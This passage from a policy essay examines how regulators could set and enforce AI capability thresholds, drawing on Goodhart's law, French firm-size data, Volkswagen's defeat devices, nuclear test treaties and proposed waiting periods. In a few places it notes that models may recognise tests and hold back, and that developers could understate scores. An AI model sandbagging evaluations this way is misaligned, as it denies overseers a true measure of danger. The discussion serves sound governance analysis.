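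If Anthropic had published such a hash for the private version of its August report, a court could later confirm what the company had written about exceeding a factor of two, but it would still need other evidence to decide whether the estimate was right.

### Who could judge whether secrecy is justified

Secrecy can benefit a company whether or not the hidden evidence is frightening. The company can hide signs that it has crossed a threshold to avoid an obligation, or publish impressive conclusions without the evidence to attract investors. METR published its assessment about two weeks before Anthropic's planned share sale. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) draws attention to that sale, to the redactions and to METR's close ties with the industry. It also calls the assessment "commissioned". Anthropic did invite METR, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating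 AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work. METR does accept access to models and free use of them.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up AI research. Even people who distrust Anthropic should give this argument some weight, because anyone who fears faster AI research has a reason to want such methods kept private. But the same argument could be used to defend redacting almost anything a company wants to keep from its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which redactions it justifies.

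The case for secrecy is stronger for the cryptographic weaknesses. Attackers could use the details against people unconnected with either company, and defenders can do useful work while the details stay secret. Government agencies also accept that the discoveries are real. A company has a much weaker case for hiding a fact that would only embarrass it or show that it had met a trigger.

METR can publicly criticise a redaction, but it acknowledged in the November assessment that its willingness to do so could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny. A better judge would see the full text without needing the company's goodwill. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Legislators could compel the company to produce it, though they would need technical advisers and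 might leak it for political reasons.

A court could hear the evidence in private, as courts already do with trade secrets, but it usually has to wait for someone to sue. A regulator could act sooner if the law let it demand the unredacted report. The regulator could make the company explain who could use each redacted passage and what harm they could do with it. It could then order the company to publish any passage it had not justified withholding.

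Intelligence agencies have the expertise to assess a cryptographic weakness, but they may also want to exploit it, so a regulator should not rely on them alone. Rival states would need to appoint judges jointly and show them the secrets each side most wants to keep from the other.

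## How indicators change once obligations depend on them

Developers have a reason to influence the figures they report, even if a regulator can read every unredacted report. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply because it seemed to predict other things they cared about, and the relationships then weakened. In a later account, which *goodharts law* (2018) reproduces, he wrote that the oil shock and other upheavals of the time could explain some of this, but he found it remarkable that the relationships broke down most for the targets the banks had chosen. He concluded that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...", which he meant as a humorous throwaway line. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*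 (2018) credits the more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to a 1997 work by Strathern.

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He cited a US experiment in Texarkana in which schools paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the test. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be valuable under normal teaching, but that they lost their value and harmed the teaching once the score became the goal.

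### Drift and manipulation

An indicator can fail without anyone cheating. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing for a proxy can break its connection with the goal, and only one requires someone working against the regulator.

The simplest, which they call regressional, comes from random error. If a model's score is its true ability plus some luck, the models with the highest scores will on average have been lucky. When ability and luck vary equally, a model that scores 20 points above average typically has a true ability only 10 points above average.

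In the extremal case, an indicator fails outside the range in which people learned to trust it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers planned for. Similarly, training compute became a worse guide to capability once developers began to train models to reason.

A regulator's own action can also break the connection between an indicator and what it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the causal case. In their example, building many windmills in one area can slow the wind that the builders had measured. A regulator might cause a similar problem by publishing its test questions, which would end up in training data and raise scores without making models more capable.

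In the adversarial case, people manipulate the indicator deliberately. According to a story that may be a legend, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

A regulator can deal with drift by regularly checking whether the indicator still predicts the danger and moving the threshold if it doesn't. This works poorly against manipulation, because developers can adapt to the new threshold as they did to the old one. To deal with manipulation, the regulator needs evidence that the developers don't control.

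### When a low score becomes valuable

High scores now attract customers and investors to AI companies. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. They combined data on two million of these contests and audited 243 models. The site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

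Singh and colleagues tested how much this privilege helped by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, so the 17-point gap is luck, but a company that could choose would have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though luck may explain part of that gap too.

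Training on the site's own questions also helped. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in one stage of training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Singh and Nan work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they have an interest in its rules. But anyone can repeat the experiment with identical copies if the site allows it.

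If a high score brought restrictions, developers could use the same freedom to report a lower one. Suppose the threshold is 50 points, a model's true score is 52, and the random error in each test has a standard deviation of 5. A single test gives a result below 50 about 34% of the time. If the developer tests ten identical copies and reports the lowest score, that score is below 50 more than 98% of the time and averages about 44.

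A low score is also easier to fake than a high one, because a model may give a wrong answer to a new problem it can solve but can't produce a solution that is beyond its ability. For example, Kaplan objects that a company could easily make its pretraining loss look worse. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a developer could report a misleadingly low score in good faith.

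Developers still need to sell their products, which gives them some reason not to understate what their models can do. A company would find it awkward to advertise the best programming model on the market while telling a regulator that the model programs badly. Drafters therefore have a reason to prefer indicators that companies already use in their marketing. This won't help much in the weapons example, since few companies would advertise that ability, and it doesn't help at all with a model that only the developer's staff use.

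### French companies with 49 employees

In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used tax data on hundreds of thousands of companies from 1995 to 2007 to look for those that had avoided the threshold.

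Garicano and colleagues started from the number of companies there would be at each size without the law. This number normally follows a power law, so its logarithm plotted against the logarithm of company size forms a straight line. With the slope they estimated, there should be about 96 companies with 50 employees for every 100 with 49. Instead, they found a bulge above the line that began at around 46 employees and peaked at 49, then a valley that lasted until about 59, after which the line continued with the same slope but lower down. Companies with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size. Of these, 12% had exactly 49 employees two years running, while only 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52 kept the same number.

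Garicano and colleagues worked out the cost of the duties from the size of these distortions. A company that hired its fiftieth worker took on a cost equal to about a fifth of one average wage, and each further worker added 2.3% of a wage. They estimated that the French economy lost 3.4% of GDP in total, mostly because wages could not fall enough to offset the cost.

But much of the clustering may have existed only in the tax data, which contained the number of employees that each company declared. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated the number from payroll records, which list every employee, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of companies that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Careless counting would not make companies suddenly more likely to leave out one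 employee when they really had 50, two when they had 51, and so on.

The companies also seem to have avoided the duties. The share with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% once the declared number of employees passed 49, but hardly changed when the real number did. The law used a different, more complicated count that was not public, so unions and employees often had to rely on the declared number.

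Garicano and colleagues had doubted that false reporting was important, because France had 2,190 inspectors and threatened heavy fines. They also saw a break in the payroll data, though a weaker one, where Askenazy and colleagues saw none. They noted that investment per worker rose near the threshold, as it would if companies bought machines instead of hiring. But investment per worker also rises if a company undercounts its workers. The pattern of missing employees is strong evidence that many companies had changed their declarations rather than their size.

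Clustering just below a threshold is a sign that companies are responding to it. A regulator needs a second source of data to learn whether they have changed what they do or only what they report.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests by turning their emissions controls fully on only during the tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 had software that detected when they were being tested. In normal driving, some emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxides as the standard allowed.

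The EPA first accused Volkswagen in September 2015, about six years after the first of these models. The discovery began with an analysis by researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, that raised questions in 2014 about the cars' emissions in actual use, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, together about $7,300 per vehicle.

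Because the official test conditions were predictable, even accurate measurements by honest testers did not reflect how much the cars emitted on the road. Regulators could not have worked out the road emissions from any clustering analysis of the official results.

### What avoidance might look like in AI

Developers could respond to a compute threshold by planning a run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.05 × 10²⁶. Anthropic's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP could reflect deliberate avoidance of the American threshold, but it could also reflect greater efficiency, and the statement gives no evidence that the law was the reason. Distillation can also keep a model below a threshold, though Epoch AI gives a commercial reason for its popularity: smaller models are usually faster and need less computing to run.

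Outsiders can't yet settle the matter by looking for a bulge like the one in the French data. Garicano and colleagues had about 200,000 manufacturing companies to study, but only a handful of AI models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2026. Outside estimates are also too rough. In the model of French companies, the bulge almost disappears once the typical error in the size figures reaches about 65%, and an estimate of a closed AI model's training compute can easily be off by more than that. Regulators could use the developers' own figures, but would then have to check them against electricity or cloud computing bills, much as Askenazy and colleagues used payroll records.

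A developer could also choose a favourable test. In one small case that suggests this could happen, Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no" when it assessed the risk from automated research. This may have been an honest mistake, but a company that wants a particular result is less likely to look for mistakes that support it.

If an obligation begins only when a test reveals a capability, the developer has a reason to test late. Suppose a capability doubles every four months and the developer tests every six. If the capability crosses the threshold just after one test, it will be at almost three times the threshold by the next. Anthropic has admitted that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a threshold had been crossed. This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but not that the company acted on it.

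Companies may relabel what they do to fall outside a rule's definitions. If duties apply only to new models, a developer may call its next model an update. The European rule on modifying someone else's model normally applies only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so a company could avoid it by making three successive modifications of 30% each, unless the regulator added them up. Companies already contest such definitions openly, as Zalando did over its user count.

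Singh and colleagues documented how AI companies could select high scores when those were valuable. There is much weaker evidence that companies deliberately avoid AI thresholds, but few AI rules have yet imposed duties burdensome enough to be worth avoiding. Good behaviour under light reporting duties is therefore weak evidence of what developers would do if an indicator's value could stop a product.

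### Countermeasures and what they cost

A tester can keep its questions secret and replace them regularly. This would have defeated the Texarkana contractors, who needed to know what was on the test. It is less effective against a developer that wants a low score, because a model that does badly on a whole subject will fail any set of questions about it.

Secrecy also makes the tester harder to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on evaluators that hide some or all of their methods. If outsiders can't read the questions, they can't find the faulty ones, which would lower every score. Changing the questions makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, so the tester has to run some models on both sets, which adds to the expense.

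To stop companies from picking their best result, Singh and colleagues recommended that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. A regulator could similarly require developers to register each test before running it. Counting only the highest result would remove the benefit of repeated testing, but would penalize careful developers for testing more. In the earlier example, the highest of ten scores would average almost 60 for a model whose true score was 52. An average of all registered results would be fairer, provided the developer tried equally hard in every test.

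Random inspection addresses the weakness that Volkswagen exploited. Inspectors could test the version of a model that customers use, on a date the developer doesn't know in advance. They don't have to test every model. If they examine one in five at random, a developer that cheats on five models has a 67% chance of having at least one of them picked. The inspection must still be good enough to reveal the cheating, and inspectors need a right of access to unreleased models. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for software like Volkswagen's in its regular oversight.

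Using several indicators makes avoidance harder if a developer can't easily change them all at once. A company that understated its training compute would also have to explain its electricity use, chip purchases and the performance of the resulting model. Campbell hoped multiple indicators would reduce the problem, but knew that others doubted it.

How a rule combines indicators affects both how easily a developer can avoid the obligation and how often false alarms trigger it. If the obligation begins when any one of three indicators crosses its threshold, the developer has to keep all three below their thresholds to avoid it. But if each indicator has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Requiring all three to cross makes false alarms very rare, but then the developer can avoid the obligation by keeping just one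 indicator below its threshold.

French companies faced no tax penalty for an error in the headcount on a tax return, but an error in the payroll records for the same employees could bring heavy fines. The spike appeared in the tax return headcount. Penalties probably don't fully explain this, since payroll software produced many of the payroll reports automatically. Even so, the comparison suggests basing the obligation on a record that companies already have good reasons to keep accurate.

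Large penalties have drawbacks where the true value is uncertain. The European rules on training compute, for example, allow a 30% margin of error, so a regulator could find it hard to prove that a developer had lied rather than chosen a convenient estimate. Severe fines might also lead companies to stop publishing anything the law didn't require. And a penalty for false reports must be weighed against what a developer would lose by telling the truth, for example about an incident it might otherwise hide.

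### Steep and gradual obligations

Drafters can also make avoidance less profitable by increasing duties gradually above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 units of compute, and a developer loses $0.5 million in profit for each unit it cuts from a planned run because the model is worse. Under a steep rule, every run above 100 units triggers duties that cost $20 million. Under a gradual rule, the duties cost nothing at 100 units and $0.2 million more for each unit above that, so both rules cost the same for a run of 200 units.

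| Planned run (units) | Profit lost by shrinking to 100 | Saved under the steep rule | Saved under the gradual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | $5 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| 120 | $10 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| 140 | $20 million | $20 million | $8 million |
| 160 | $30 million | $20 million | $12 million |
| 200 | $50 million | $20 million | $20 million |

Under the steep rule, the developer gains by shrinking any run planned between 100 and 140 units, so runs would cluster just below the threshold. The developer never gains by shrinking a run under the gradual rule, which also makes lying less attractive. A developer that runs 110 units and reports 100 saves $20 million under the steep rule and $2 million under the gradual one.

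If the gradual duties rose by more than $0.5 million a unit, the developer would again shrink every run to 100. Even a small jump can matter, since the one that Garicano and colleagues estimated was only a fifth of one worker's wage.

Many duties, such as having an embedded evaluator, can't increase smoothly. A rule can still add duties in several smaller steps, for example registration, then outside testing, then audits, and only later limits on release. If the $20 million came in four steps of $5 million, at 100, 125, 150 and 175 units, no developer would gain by shrinking a run by more than 10 units. However, more thresholds create more borderline cases to argue about. And if the danger appears suddenly, as it might when a model becomes able to guide a novice all the way to a weapon, the steps must come early enough for the full safeguards to be ready by then.

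### When avoidance is what the rule wants

People who want limits now could object that much of this is not a failure. If a company trains a smaller model to stay below a threshold, and the smaller model is less dangerous, the rule has worked. Training runs that cluster just below a computing cap comply with it. A developer that kept dangerous biological information out of a model's training data to stay below a weapons threshold would also have done what the drafters hoped, as long as users couldn't easily restore it.

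The French dispute shows a limit of this argument. A company that really stays at 49 employees obeys the law, even if it would have been more productive at 60, but one that has 55 and declares 49 gives its workers none of the intended protection. Similarly, a developer that stays below a compute threshold by giving up some capability has reduced the risk, while one that uses distillation to reach that capability anyway has only reduced its measured compute. The second developer may have done nothing dishonest, so penalties for misreporting won't help. The regulator has to test the smaller model directly for the dangerous capability, and needs the power to apply the duties if the model has it.

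## Writing the trigger into a commitment, a law or a treaty

A regulator that finds a dangerous capability in a small model can act on it only if the rule gives it that power. Drafters also have to decide who acts when the trigger fires, how several indicators combine, how the threshold changes and what ends the obligation. Promises often leave these points unspecified. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That is an if-then commitment, but its indicator is the company's own opinion, which outsiders cannot observe.

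### Automatic and discretionary responses

An automatic response starts as soon as the tester reports a crossing, while a discretionary one starts only if an official decides it should. In the weapons example, an automatic rule would require the two safeguards on the day of the report. Under a discretionary rule, the report would go to a regulator, who could require the safeguards, ask for more tests or do nothing.

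Amodei wants the government to be able to block both commercial releases and internal training if they pose an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but thinks disputes over such judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. An official can excuse a false alarm, but can give in to a company that insists a real crossing is a false alarm. Officials may also favour some companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says limits on computing have the advantage of applying equally to every frontier company, so a government can't easily use them to punish one it dislikes.

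A rule can also start the response automatically and let an authority vote to stop it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any of the other participants could report serious non-compliance to the UN Security Council. Earlier sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later despite Russian and Chinese objections. An AI treaty could work the same way, so that a deadlock between rivals would let the restriction take effect.

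Drafters of a national law must also decide what legal effect being below the threshold has. If it were a defence in court, developers would have another reason to stay just under the threshold. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm caused by its carelessness, and that states should mostly be free to go further than a federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points.

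### Combining two indicators

Suppose a rule uses two indicators, such as a laboratory trial with novices and an expert review of the model's answers. Suppose also that each gives a false alarm for 5% of the models below the threshold and misses 30% of those above it, and that their errors are independent.

If either indicator is enough to trigger the obligation, a harmless model avoids it only when neither indicator gives a false alarm, so the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. The rule misses 0.3², or 9%, of dangerous models, because both indicators have to miss them. If the rule requires both indicators, the false alarm rate falls to 0.05², or 0.25%, but the rule misses 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of dangerous models.

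Errors are rarely independent. A model that recognises tests and holds back may fool both indicators, and two benchmarks may share problems that the model memorised. If each indicator errs with probability p and the correlation between their errors is r, both err together with probability

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

| Rule | Error | Independent (r = 0) | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | False alarm | 9.75% | 7.4% | 5% |
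| Either is enough | Missed crossing | 9% | 19.5% | 30% |
| Both required | False alarm | 0.25% | 2.6% | 5% |
| Both required | Missed crossing | 51% | 40.5% | 30% |

Correlation between the indicators makes both rules behave more like a single indicator. A drafter who assumes the indicators are independent will therefore expect too much safety from the first rule and too few false alarms from the second. A second indicator is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the first. METR's time horizons and the ECI are a poor pair, because the horizons are one of the ECI's inputs. A capability test and an inspection of the training records would probably be a better pair.

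Drafters choosing between the rules have to compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a missed crossing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are truly above the threshold and the indicators' errors are independent. Acting on either indicator then produces about 88 false alarms and 9 missed crossings, while requiring both produces about 2 false alarms and 51 missed crossings. Acting on either is better if a missed crossing does more than about twice as much harm as a false alarm. A single indicator produces 45 false alarms and 30 missed crossings, exactly halfway between the two rules, so it never does better than the better of them, and its only advantage is that it costs less to measure.

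A drafter can require both indicators without meaning to. If a law requires testing only for models above a compute threshold and restricts only those that fail, a dangerous model is restricted only if it exceeds the threshold and fails the test. Lowering the compute threshold reduces the number of dangerous models missed. If the compute threshold missed only 5% of dangerous models and sent half of the harmless ones on to testing, the two stages together would miss 33.5% of dangerous models and wrongly restrict 2.5% of harmless ones. Drafters can also tie two responses to the same pair of indicators, requiring extra testing when either is triggered and a halt only when both are.

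### Revising the threshold

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for agreements on advanced AI and found compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Proposals also differ on how often to revise the threshold. One would have member states meet at least once a year, while other researchers suggested revising it every couple of months. If training efficiency tripled every year, a threshold that was right when it was set would be about 20% too high after two months and three times too high after a year.

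Frequent revision requires a body that can act quickly. If every member state had to agree, any one of them could block a change that hurt its own companies. The parties could instead schedule changes in the treaty itself, for example by cutting the threshold each year to a third of its previous value unless they voted otherwise. That would keep the limit from going out of date during a deadlock, but if efficiency improved more slowly than expected, the limit would gradually come to restrict harmless models.

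### What ends the obligation

Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, developers pause certain work when one of them finds a dangerous capability, then analyse the capability and put precautions in place. They may resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. Ending the pause therefore requires a second decision, which needs its own indicator, threshold and decision-maker.

*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, which imagines how the company would respond to a future crisis, quotes a requirement in version 3 of Anthropic's policy to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it has lost its lead. A rival could therefore end the obligation by catching up, even if Anthropic's model had become no safer.

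A fixed period is much easier to check because it depends only on the date. But it ends on time even if testers have just found a serious problem, unless the rule lets someone extend it.

How a limit ends can also affect how dangerous the following months are. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to unusually rapid progress later only if developers suddenly escape the limit and can then largely catch up to where they would have been. Developers that kept buying chips during a pause would be well placed to catch up. Drafters could reduce the jump by raising the limit in steps, with new tests at each step.

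### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union spent years arguing over a numerical threshold that neither could measure well from outside. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Neither country ratified the treaty at first, but both said they would respect the limit from 1976.

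American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from their seismic waves. They knew how yield related to seismic magnitude at their own test site in Nevada, but waves from the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan lost less energy, so the same explosion looked bigger. Magnitude typically rises by about 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield. An uncorrected difference of 0.3 in magnitude between the sites would therefore multiply the estimate by 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a legal 150-kiloton test would appear to be about 377 kilotons.

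In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the evidence was consistent with compliance. In 1988 each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. A new protocol in June 1990 set out how to measure yields. For tests planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could lower a cable into a hole near the explosive and calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, or use seismic stations inside the testing country. It could inspect the site for tests planned above 35 kilotons. The treaty took effect that December, more than 16 years after it was signed and about two months after the last Soviet test.

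Measurement began at a third of the limit or less, so neither side had to prove a violation before it could inspect. The two governments had also agreed early on that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI agreement could copy both features. Like the two countries, developers could also calibrate their measures before any obligation depended on the results, in their case by testing each other's older models. But a training run produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves that let other countries detect a large nuclear test.

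### Three designs for a treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which crossing a compute threshold triggers close oversight, but not a ban. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes, such as the UK's, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

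*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at MIRI drafted in 2025, would impose limits immediately. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. States would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

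A third proposal, from September 2026, borrows the idea of breakout time from the Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a nuclear bomb. It would cap AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team that broke the rules would still need two or three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities.

| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | 2025 draft agreement | Breakout-time proposal |
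|---|---|---|---|
| When limits begin | When the institutes find the risk unacceptable | As soon as the agreement takes effect | As soon as the pause takes effect |
| What the parties watch | Training compute, then audits | Training compute, chips and research | Model capability, chips and research |
| Who can change the limits | A flexible structure that adapts to new research | An executive council led by the United States and China | The authority overseeing the pause, which can also lower them |

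The conditional treaty burdens harmless projects the least. But the institutes would have to show that a risk was unacceptable, and Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe the testing this relies on as an immature science. Some of the proposals they reviewed would instead make developers provide evidence that a model is safe. With today's tests, neither side may be able to prove its case, so which side has the burden of proof could matter more than where the compute threshold is set.

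The 2025 draft avoids that problem by covering far more. At the prices used earlier for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a run at its lower threshold of 10²² FLOP would cost about $11,000, and one at its upper threshold of 10²⁴ about $1.1 million. Many university projects would therefore need approval. A shipping container with 100 H100s could pass the lower threshold in about three days and the upper one in less than ten months, so the draft relies on tracking chips as well as finding buildings. It also bans some research, because better methods would weaken the compute limit. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years would achieve as much as one of 9 × 10²⁴ today, which is about twice the compute DeepSeek used for its R1 model.

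The breakout proposal is meant to give governments enough time to notice cheating and respond. Nobody can observe breakout time, so the parties would have to estimate it and convert the estimate into limits on models and chips. Suppose the danger lay six doublings of time horizon above the permitted level. A secret team that doubled the horizon every four months would reach it in two years, but one that doubled it every two months would need only one year. Because the estimate could be this far off, the author wants a large margin, and would accept an estimate of three years even if the true figure turned out to be one. He thinks AI may be only one or two years from improving itself without human help, so meeting the target could mean destroying the weights of some of today's best models.

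### Waiting periods

Amodei's November proposal is much milder. A developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

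*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version for every model that "advances the frontier". Separately, the company is delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks, moving the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend this delay if necessary.

A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because the developer keeps working with its previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 60-day wait sets the developer back about 10 days of work at the new speed. If it would double the speed of research, the setback is 30 days. The rule therefore delays research most when AI is speeding up its own development most, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to object to the rule.

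annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, worked out how to write such a rule. The developer files a hash of the model's weights with an auditor, which starts the clock, and may use that version only for safety testing until the wait is over. Further training of the same model can continue. The rule covers a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer can't escape by releasing many small improvements. In an emergency, the auditor can let the developer use one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

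The hash identifies the weights the developer filed, but doesn't show how the developer uses them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a waiting period depends on audited compute records, because a company could otherwise run the new model on unmonitored computers.

Outsiders have the same difficulty with Anthropic's six-week delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later training it had already planned. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. Embedded evaluators could answer the question better by checking the plans made before the decision.

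### Modelled delays and caps on research computing

The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to estimate how long these measures would delay several milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
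|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60–90 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait of 14 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
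| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| Research computing capped at 15% | Very rapid AI-driven progress | About a year | Dean and Larsen |

The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies follow the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they come from the same model. Lifland reports wide uncertainty and thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. Even if the true figure is several times higher, the delay will mostly provide time to improve security. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped pacing would gain a year or two, far more than a 60-day wait would provide.

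Dean and Larsen's estimate assumes that from January 2027 companies may use only 15% of their computing for research into new capabilities. They think the extra year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more lasting. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also predicts a large effect. In its model, halving the growth of computing halves the growth of time horizons, so a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 7.2 months. But the model assumes that research needs computing for experiments, and it rules out runaway progress from better software alone.

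elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judged caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them, since a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect later. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that limits on inputs such as computing look fairly easy to game. He would use them in sequence with safety requirements and limits on how much progress companies may make at a time.

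A rule can also make research more expensive without stopping it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a progressive tax on research computing up to a hard cap, and a separate cap on each training run. The tax would address harms that grow gradually, and the caps would address dangers that could appear suddenly.

One economic model casts some doubt on the need to cut research into new capabilities at all. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) found that moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better. But the regulator in his model can delay each capability only up to a deadline, so the result is only weak evidence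 about a long pause.

### Limits now or limits on a condition

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes the AI Futures Project's case against waiting for a finding of danger. Westover criticises a rule that lets a company continue unless outside auditors reject its argument that a model is safe. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. He expects auditors under commercial pressure to approve dangerous models, because nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

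Westover also thinks a company that slows down now shows rivals that it is serious, while a promise to stop later is hard to believe and might take effect too late for states to coordinate. A finding that a model is dangerous also doesn't cover every risk, since thieves could steal a company's research methods before it has built a dangerous model. A cap on research computing doesn't require agreement about how dangerous a model is, and he thinks recent incidents already justify such a cap. As a stopgap, he suggests cutting research computing to zero or to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or banning the use of models less than six months old in AI research.

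These are strong arguments against relying on safety findings alone, but they don't show how much slowing is enough. A cap could also hold back useful work for years if the danger turned out to be distant. Westover prefers limits that take account of the whole situation, but would use simple caps because companies and legislators can't easily agree on anything better.

In another article, the AI Futures Project argues for conditional limits. It says a constant cap on computing gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is worth more later, when the risks are higher and AI can help with safety research. A limit tied to danger would slow companies when it mattered most. It would also reward them for using safer methods, which a cap on computing does not. People who think the danger is remote could accept such a rule too, as Karnofsky hoped.

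In the group's example of an ideal condition, each company would have to keep the risk of an existential catastrophe to about 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors. With three companies at that limit, the total risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group chose such a high figure because it estimated the risk of an unrestrained race at 75%. But assessors can't yet agree on whether a company has crossed a threshold, so they are unlikely to be able to tell 1% from 3%. At 3%, the total risk would reach 40% in less than six months.

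### Whether rival states would comply

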